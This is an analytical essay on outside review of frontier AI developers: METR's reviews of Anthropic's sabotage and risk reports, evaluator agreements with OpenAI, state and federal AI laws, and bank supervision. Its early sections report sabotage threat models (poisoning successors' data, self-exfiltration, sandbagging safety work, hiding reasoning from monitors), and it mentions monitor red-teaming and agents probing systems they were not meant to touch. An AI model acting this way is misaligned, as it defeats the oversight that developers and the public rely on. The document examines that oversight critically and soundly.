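Anthropic published its first risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, on October 28, 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described it as practice for duties that Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, might later impose. The report covers sabotage, meaning actions that a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions, and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It concludes that the risk from Anthropic's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible.

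The pilot covered Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, along with future models that stayed within stated limits. It considered nine ways a model could make a later catastrophe more likely, such as poisoning its successors' training data, copying itself out of the company, or deliberately doing poor work on safety research. The low rating rested on three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes, it could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. All three claims are about the model, and the first soon stopped being true of its successors. By the spring of 2026, METR was seeing agents finish some projects that take experts days or weeks.

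METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. The evaluators had read the unredacted report and a critique by another Anthropic team, interviewed key employees, and asked whether anyone at the company had blown the whistle about the report. Their main disagreement with the report was that they thought Opus 4 might act on misaligned "instincts" without writing out any reasoning that would reveal them, though they thought this unlikely. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed only 3 and 9, partly because the review had led Anthropic to fix some of them in its report.

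In March 2026, METR published separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on a single model, Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). The first version was dated February 11, and METR received the revision on March 3. Because the reviews were separate, readers could see what Anthropic had changed. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for this work and showed the reviewers five passages it had removed from the public text.

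Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report covered more than one model. In its section on automated research and development, Anthropic argued that neither Opus 4.6 nor any of its less capable models was likely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR (2026) reviewed this section in May and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it, a possibility Anthropic had missed.

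METR nevertheless accepted that the risk was very low, because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's evidence. The most useful part of the review is its finding that Anthropic had reached a defensible conclusion by a poor argument, because the same argument could fail badly with a stronger model.

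The next report, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), describes the company as of July 15. Its most capable model then was an unreleased one it calls "Model 2", which it considered slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5. The 186-page report also covers how Anthropic monitors its own use of AI, isolates models during training and testing, protects model weights, reviews code changes, and decides whether a model may be used internally. This is an organization-level assessment, although Anthropic wrote it itself.

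Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but said the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating. It rated the risk from automated R&D "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from a cybersecurity angle, finds noticeably less conviction behind that rating, because models had reached the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests and the scores could no longer measure how far their capabilities exceeded those tests.

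The same commentary notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that catch dangerous requests, and retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Nobody at the company had noticed the gap. More testing of the model would not necessarily have exposed it, because tests on a helpful-only version measure what the model knows, not whether the filters are working.

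The February 24 report came a little under five months before the July 15 cutoff of the next one, and Anthropic revised its rules on coverage dates in between. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. At that speed, five months bring roughly as much progress as nine months did before, so a reviewer on a fixed schedule has more to catch up on each time.

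### Two reviews of the August report

METR reviewed two sections of the August report with very different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their October 20 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it made no redactions. The reviewers adjusted some wording after hearing from the company but changed none of their conclusions.

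In this kind of review, the reviewer can test a company's argument but not the facts it relies on. If a company writes that its monitors cover 90% of its agents' activity, the reviewer can question whether 90% is enough but cannot verify the figure. Anthropic did not use its veto here, but if it had, the public might never have learned of the blocked review, just as it might never learn of a silent withdrawal from METR's pilot. It is also a little odd that the section closest to loss of control got a lighter review, while METR did its most intensive work on the speed of research.

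That work produced METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5. Anthropic had shared a private version of the August report and extensive other internal data with METR. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's policy. These judgments are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come well before the danger.

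The private version explains much of the disagreement. Anthropic had publicly described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that the speed-up was 1.97 by one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

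Anthropic had already written down its doubts, and METR's access let it compare them with the public wording. A reviewer with only the public report could have criticized the reasoning, as METR did in May, but could not have seen that the company's private estimate was so close to 2.

The two reviews don't isolate the effect of access, however, because they covered different sections and different risks. The October reviewers might have had little to dispute even with full access. METR's May and November reviews make a fairer comparison because both examined the section on automated R&D. In May, METR had some non-public material and mostly found faults in the argument. In November, it had far more material and could question whether Anthropic had applied its own threshold correctly.

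METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, writing that in her personal reading the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the remark. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, though its policy allows either basis.

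METR's review was also late for the models it concerned. It appeared sixteen weeks after July 15, and by then Anthropic had newer ones.

### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

On the same day, METR published its assessment of AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic. Acceleration matters for loss of control because a company that uses AI to help build the next AI may improve its models faster than its safeguards, and because an AI agent involved in that work has more chances to affect its successors.

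METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic also gave them forecasts for a future model. Brinsa reports that they neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Brinsa also reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, although METR got more access than it had expected.

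The published part of the estimate depends largely on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only how precisely METR could score each model. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR's two explanations for the drop are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look steeper than it was.

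Mowshowitz argues that a reader who saw only the public models could still believe that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos generation, and then returned to its usual pace. Scores from newer, unreleased internal models made a lasting change look more plausible and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. An outsider who tested every model on its release day would not have had those scores or the dates when Anthropic's staff began using the models.

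Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They based this on the index and on evidence that Anthropic would not let METR publish. A speedup near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Mowshowitz notes that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which is some reason to think it was not just confirming what it already believed.

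It is harder to say how much of this acceleration is due to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, and a researcher at Anthropic suggested that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guesses, with what it calls substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the rate has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding significant despite these doubts, but points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Nobody has shown that messier work has sped up as much.

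In informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff said the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but it could still be consistent with the lower estimate. If AI makes 55% of a project twelve times faster and the other 45%, such as waiting for a training run, stays as slow as before, the project takes 0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.5 of the original time, so it finishes about twice as fast.

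METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether its findings depended on that material. It reported that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, but gave no more exact figure. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

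METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year, for example, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Readers have to take this alarming conclusion on trust, and METR acknowledged that they must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Even the missing evidence might not settle the question, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

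Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is self-serving, but it is also a real safety argument, since publishing methods for faster AI research would probably speed up everyone. The argument applies far less to other subjects. METR judged the redactions in the 2025 pilot small and reasonable, and a review of permissions or monitoring would usually contain fewer commercial secrets than a review of research speed. Mowshowitz proposes that Congress obtain the full report, which would allow a check on METR's reasoning without giving competitors the evidence.

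Cotra had argued in September that outside investigators should spend less effort verifying companies' safety claims and more producing new evidence, because the claims are too imprecise to prove or disprove. The Anthropic assessment produced new evidence, but most of the strongest evidence stayed inside the company, so scientists elsewhere could not challenge it or build on it.

METR lists two risk assessment exercises so far, one from February to March 2026 and one from August to October. The later dates match those of the Anthropic assessment, so that exercise appears to have covered one company and one question, while the pilot covered four companies. METR's proposal for assessing loss of control includes two further questions that a finding of faster research does not answer: what a developer's internal incidents show about its models' intentions, and whether its agents could get away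 with serious harm.

### The September pledges and the terms that followed

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept to its safety practices, report incidents, and help to assess training as well as finished models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei committing Anthropic to this step regardless of what others do. Sam Altman pledged on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, both companies also promised to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord requires less than the two chief executives offered, because a company can work with an outside auditor without giving it employee-like access.

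*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 15, 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic compared the team's six members to the resident examiners whom supervisors place inside large banks. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture are also evaluating Anthropic, with less access and narrower rights to publish. Anthropic was in early talks with other organizations, including Hugging Face.

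OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms at length.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | Some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, according to what each assessment needs |
| Scope | Risks from Anthropic's models and its safety practices | Specific questions agreed with each assessor |
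| Duration | Ongoing | A first phase, lasting four months for Apollo Research |
| Publication | METR publishes its results and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI. They will examine whether models were rewarded in training for working against their developer, whether demanding tests can bring out such behavior, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems, and the alerts those systems have raised. Apollo will publish two reports and list in them the questions it could not assess.

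METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behavior in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. This is a sensible place to begin because OpenAI found, in its review after the July attack, that some such training had rewarded models for probing systems they should have left alone. METR can set its own priorities only within that run.

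OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on another assessment of the company's monitors. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee had already spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring, and METR's *Updates* for October 22 reports that they found new vulnerabilities. Such attacks show how a monitor fails where it is running. The problem in July was that OpenAI had no such monitor on its cybersecurity evaluations, and finding a gap like that requires a reviewer who can ask about the whole company.

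Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. The work may well make the models safer, but it gives the public little basis for judging OpenAI.

### Disputes over the terms

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements, since nobody forced the company to sign them, but says they do not provide the employee-level access that Altman promised. OpenAI says the agreements are the first phase of a longer effort and fulfill its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but notes that the announcement omits Altman's September 12 pledge and suspects that OpenAI is retreating from it. Former OpenAI safety researchers have called the conditions unacceptable, and other critics object to the limits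 on access.

The critics are right about scope. An employee who hears about a worrying alarm in the cafeteria can ask a colleague about it the same afternoon, but an assessor whose agreement covers one training run may have no right to follow up on an alarm from elsewhere. OpenAI can fairly reply that a first phase can't cover everything and that specific questions are easier to answer well. OpenAI's decision about whether to widen the access when Apollo's four months end should make it clearer whether the company is retreating.

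A less conspicuous term bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week. If the logs are too incomplete to verify this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but cannot report what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI against rumor and honest mistakes. It also gives OpenAI a say over whether Apollo can publish staff accounts, the evidence that matters most when records are poor, as they may be after an incident.

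The two companies are closer on redaction. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. METR had much the same right at Anthropic, and Anthropic still withheld most of the best evidence. METR's assessment began two months before the October announcement, so it is an imperfect guide to how narrow Anthropic's future redactions will be. Even so, an evaluator with generous access and no risk of a veto can still publish conclusions that others cannot check.

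Gyges criticizes Anthropic's arrangement, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic socially to be independent, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The last objection is the hardest to answer, because Anthropic can dismiss its evaluators, while a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Staffing is easier to fix, since METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But six people are still few for a company whose agents work around the clock.

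METR says that it has also piloted risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and xAI has given it access to models. Either the company or METR can end such a pilot when it chooses, and the company does not promise employee-like access.

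## Laws that place duties on the developer rather than the model

Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily admitted the evaluators now working inside them. A law could make such review compulsory, but its drafters would first have to decide whom it binds. Most proposals for regulating frontier AI have started with the model, usually with the computing power used to train it. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that American law should start with the company. Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House's science and technology office.

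Their argument covers both the trigger, which is the test for whether the law applies to a company, and what the company must do once it applies. A legislature could accept either part alone.

### Training compute or research spending

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This threshold was a rough way to pick out the generation after GPT-4, and nobody had shown that models become dangerous at that point. Around the time of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which improved largely by reasoning for longer before answering. It also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold.

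Operations are also hard to count. Suppose a company uses 0.8 × 10^26 operations to train a model and another 0.3 × 10^26 to generate practice problems for that training. The model exceeds the threshold only if the operations used to generate the problems count. Failed training runs and models that keep learning after release raise the same difficulty. Two states could settle these questions differently, and a company could plan its training to stay just below the threshold. Lawmakers could instead apply the law when a model shows a specified dangerous behavior, but then a developer could stay unregulated by not looking for it.

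The paper's sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only illustrative. Accountants can also disagree about how much a company spent on this research, especially if it has many other businesses, as Google does. But such disagreements matter only for companies near the threshold, and the set of companies that spend this much changes far more slowly than the set of leading models.

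### Risks that belong to no single model

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with drug makers. American regulators mostly regulate drugs product by product but often regulate a financial company as a whole. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its processes can quickly make a safe product risky. A pill already in the pharmacy does not usually become more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does next.

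The contrast between the pill and the bank is a little too simple, since regulators also inspect drug factories because a drug maker can contaminate its next batch. A model whose weights anyone can download also resembles the pill, because its developer can do little about it after release. But a model that runs on the developer's own servers, with permissions that staff can change at any time, is much more like the bank.

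Some risks in the paper do not come from a model's properties. A foreign government might steal a valuable training algorithm and build powerful models of its own. A company might fail to properly vet a new hire who then sabotages its safety systems, or it might quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent this.

Other risks come from combinations of models. The paper describes a hypothetical case in which a highly capable agent has no dangerous knowledge of biology but a weaker model does. Each might pass its own tests, yet the two could be dangerous together. A misaligned model could also help to train or monitor its successors. The July 19 break-in at OpenAI was a real case of models combining, in which one model's agents used what earlier agents had left behind.

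Regulating the company also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust, combine and extend their models, so a rule that requires a report for each new one invites disputes. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in the models it is training, storing or deploying. It might also have to report major decisions between those dates. They do not propose an interval or endorse a particular set of duties. The options they list range from simple disclosure to the licensing and continuous inspection that nuclear plants face.

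### Shell companies and small developers

A company that spends $1.8 billion a year could try to avoid a law that applies at $1 billion in annual spending by dividing the work among three subsidiaries that spend $600 million each. American law already has ways to deal with similar arrangements. Bank regulators ask whether companies are under common control, labor law can treat linked companies as one employer, and courts can hold the owners of a shell company liable for its obligations. Only five to ten American companies build frontier systems, so Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a sudden reorganization to be obvious.

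A control test works well for subsidiaries, but less well when independent companies share the work, as when a startup trains its models on computers that a minority investor pays for. Neither company controls the other, so their spending might not be combined under the test. A drafter could write a rule for such arrangements, but the definition of spending would then start to look as complicated as the definition of compute.

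Smaller developers are a harder problem. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialized models might prove at least as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. That objection is stronger against a spending trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating the largest companies may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely. They still think it would be necessary, because new kinds of risk are likely to appear at the frontier first. They admit they have no very good answer for risky models behind the frontier, though they favor investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

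I find the objection strongest for biological weapons, where a malicious person might need only one small model. It is weaker for loss of control inside a company, because the damage there depends partly on how many agents the company runs and what it lets them access, and the largest developers run the most agents and give them the most access. But a small company with monitoring like Birch's could still lose track of its agents.

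### California, New York and Illinois

California enacted SB 53, a lighter successor to SB 1047, in September 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Which duties apply depends on both the model and the company. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law covers any developer that trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of the demanding duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in combined revenue the year before. Counting affiliates prevents a large company from avoiding these duties simply by developing the model in a subsidiary with little revenue.

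Revenue is a poor measure of loss-of-control risk, however. A well-funded company that sells nothing and keeps its best models for its own research could spend billions without counting as large under a revenue test, but the research-spending test would cover it.

The compute threshold also limits the duties themselves, which concern a company's "frontier models", defined in the law as models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a covered company gave its engineers' passwords to a capable agent trained with less than that, the duties on internal use would not clearly apply. It is also hard to tell which companies the law covers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Epoch AI estimates that only three notable models had passed 10^26 operations by May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. CSIS infers that the law would cover only those two developers.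 That may be too few, because the law also counts unreleased models and training that has only begun, which outsiders cannot easily see.

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must address the security of unreleased weights, internal governance, and the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight. The developer must review it at least once a year. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. These summaries are confidential. An analysis by the California Legislature lists this among the late changes to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For the smallest company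 that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, but it is unclear whether the July attack on Hugging Face would qualify. Three of the four definitions require death, injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit that behavior. This exclusion might not apply because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception, but whether the attack meets the rest of the definition is debatable.

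The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is very similar. It uses the same trigger, also covers internal use, and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours and need the state's agreement to submit their internal-use summaries on a different schedule. Large developers must also file an ownership statement and renew it every two years. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and charge developers for its costs.

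Neither California nor New York requires an outside audit. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier version of SB 53 that required annual audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The legislature dropped the audit requirement before passing the bill. New York removed a similar requirement after fierce opposition, according to CSIS.

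In July 2026 Illinois became the third state to pass such a law and the first to require an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect in January 2027, with audits beginning in 2028. The company must give the auditor all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes, though it can forbid note-taking and require the auditor to work on the company's premises. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but cannot make the payment depend on the result, and neither may hold a financial interest in the other.

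An auditor under the Illinois act will check whether the company has substantially complied with the act, which includes following its own framework. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. This goes well beyond a model evaluation. But the act does not require the auditor to decide whether the framework is good enough, so a company whose framework promises little could pass by following it. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It can also redact the copy it shows the state, although another clause implies that officials may sometimes hold an unredacted one.

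### Europe and Congress

The EU AI Act bases a developer's duties on the model. Its strictest rules for general-purpose AI apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. According to CSIS, the lower threshold covers about fifteen more models. The European AI Office can also designate a smaller model that it considers a systemic risk, which partly answers the objection about small developers. The act requires evaluation, risk management, incident reporting and cybersecurity but leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice.

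Companies that sign the code agree to have outsiders evaluate their models. They can skip this if a model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if they cannot find qualified evaluators. Both exceptions depend heavily on judgment. The code also often focuses on the model, so an outside evaluation under it need not examine how the company handles an alarm. The act applies to models that companies place on the European market, so it is unclear whether it covers a prototype that never leaves the company.

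In the United States, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the draft would require audits every six months by federally licensed private verifiers, plus extra audits whenever the licensing agency's director requested one. The verifiers would judge whether a company had complied and whether its framework, governance and monitoring were adequate. Illinois requires less extensive audits, once a year.

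The two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and shows its referral to two House committees the same day. Its trigger is again a model above 10^26 operations. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, higher tiers depend on what a developer and its affiliates have spent on AI development over the previous 36 months. This spending test would cover a rich company with no sales, which California's revenue test misses. The bill includes reporting on internal use, and the largest developers would need licensed verifiers.

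Senate negotiators were working on a different draft in September. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Only the duty of care is directed at the company rather than the model.

| Law or proposal | Trigger | Internal deployment | Review interval | Outside check |
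|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Model above 10^26 operations, plus company revenue for the main duties | Covered | Framework yearly; internal-use summaries every three months by default | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | Covered | Same as California | Not required |
| Illinois act (from January 2027; audits from 2028) | Same as California | Covered | Same as California, plus a yearly audit | Compliance audit |
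| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Model above 10^25 operations, or designated | Uncertain for models never placed on the market | Framework, generally yearly | Model evaluation, with exceptions |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Model above 10^26 operations, with tiers by company spending | Reporting required | Ongoing assessments | Licensed verifiers for the largest developers |

Congress could also weaken state laws. The June draft would have restricted them for three years, and the Senate draft would override them. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, promises a uniform national standard for auditing and reporting. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own only if the federal law requires equivalent audits. Congress could remove that condition, possibly before the first Illinois audit.

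### What the published frameworks contain

All three state laws depend heavily on a document that the company writes. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published by Stelling, Murray and colleagues in December 2025, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria covered identifying risks, analyzing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored only 52%.

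Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would accept, said what level of capability would make them pause development, or had a systematic way to look for risks they had not thought of. The missing pause conditions matter most for loss of control, because without written conditions a reviewer cannot check whether a company paused when it should have.

The scores measure documents, so a careful company that writes little would score badly. They also depend on the choice of criteria, and a reader who cares less about numerical risk limits would score some frameworks higher. But a tracker cited by CSIS also gave mediocre grades for keeping the safety commitments AI companies made in Seoul in 2024. Anthropic got a B–, and the other leading developers got a C or worse.

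The study came out a month before SB 53 took effect, so it covers frameworks that companies wrote voluntarily. The new duty might improve the frameworks, since California now specifies ten topics and companies know that officials will read what they write. It could also make them vaguer, because a company that promises to pause at a stated level risks a penalty if it carries on, and it can avoid most of that risk by promising only to "consider appropriate measures". California, New York and Illinois set no minimum for what the measures must achieve.

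*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group ARI, proposes that the federal government set minimum standards for every framework and revise them regularly. Developers would report every quarter on how far they had automated their own research, and safety incidents or whistleblower reports could prompt extra examinations. The plan covers internal use of models, but it keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a second threshold of $100 million a year in training costs, so it would still not cover a developer whose models all fell below both. ARI thinks private verifiers are not ready to conduct the examinations, so government examiners would do them at first, with a permanent team modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks.

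## Bank supervision and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

ARI would copy the Federal Reserve's supervision teams, and Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners. These teams and examiners are part of the American system of prudential supervision, in which government agencies check whether each bank is sound enough to keep paying its depositors. As a last resort, supervisors can end a bank's deposit insurance. Supervisors had a dedicated team on Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) and 31 unresolved findings against it when it collapsed in March 2023.

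### How supervisors review a bank

Three federal agencies share the work of supervising banks. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank, supervises some state-chartered banks and the holding companies that own banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises most of the remaining state banks. State agencies also examine the banks they charter, sometimes taking turns with a federal agency.

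The statute, which the FDIC reproduces, requires a full-scope, on-site examination of every insured bank at least once every 12 months. A small bank can wait 18 months if it has enough capital, received a good rating at its last examination, is not under a formal enforcement order, and has not come under new control in the past year, according to Justia's *2021 US Code* (2021). A bank that gets into trouble or changes hands therefore goes back to the yearly schedule. In September 2026 the agencies raised the size limit for this exception from $3 billion to $6 billion in assets. They will keep monitoring these banks remotely between examinations, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026).

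Examiners summarize their view of a bank in six ratings known as CAMELS:

- Capital adequacy, the cushion of owners' money that absorbs losses
- Asset quality, which depends mostly on how likely borrowers are to repay
- Management
- Earnings
- Liquidity, the bank's ability to pay out cash when depositors want it
- Sensitivity to market risk, such as a change in interest rates

Each rating runs from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient), and the bank also gets an overall rating on the same scale. The overall rating is not an average. A bank with a 4 for liquidity and a 2 for everything else would have a fairly good average of 2.3, but it could still run out of cash soon. The ratings are confidential, as the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* explains, so depositors and investors do not see them.

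The Fed rates holding companies with more than $100 billion in assets on a separate scale. It grades their capital, their liquidity, and their governance and controls, but gives no overall grade. The possible grades are "broadly meets expectations", "conditionally meets expectations", "deficient-1" and "deficient-2".

These large companies also have dedicated supervisory teams that follow them all year. At the biggest banks, examiners have long worked from desks inside the bank. According to the Federal Reserve, the teams meet managers and read internal risk reports every week, month or quarter, and adjust their examination plans based on what they learn. They also take part in "horizontal" examinations, in which examiners ask several banks the same questions at once. In a stress test, the Fed or the bank itself estimates what would happen to the bank in a hypothetical crisis.

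Examiners issue a finding as a "matter requiring attention" or, if it is more urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention". Both are formal demands to the bank's board, but not legal orders. For smaller matters, examiners can make an observation, which the bank may ignore.

If the bank does not fix a serious problem, the agency can negotiate an informal enforcement action, such as a memorandum of understanding that commits the board to specific repairs. Its stronger, formal powers include cease-and-desist orders and daily fines. To use them against an "unsafe or unsound practice", the agency has to show that the practice itself is dangerous. Under the OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a rule finalized in August, a bank's failure to fix a finding does not by itself count as such a practice.

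### How SVB grew and failed

SVB served mostly technology and life-science companies. Its parent company tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as investors put large sums into start-ups, which deposited the money at the bank. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its April 2023 review, the parent company had about $212 billion in assets when it failed. Most of the bank's deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly if they became worried.

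SVB invested most of this money in long-term securities while interest rates were very low. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year loses about a fifth of its market value if new bonds start to pay 4%. A bank can avoid taking that loss by holding the bond for the full ten years, but not if it has to sell early to repay depositors.

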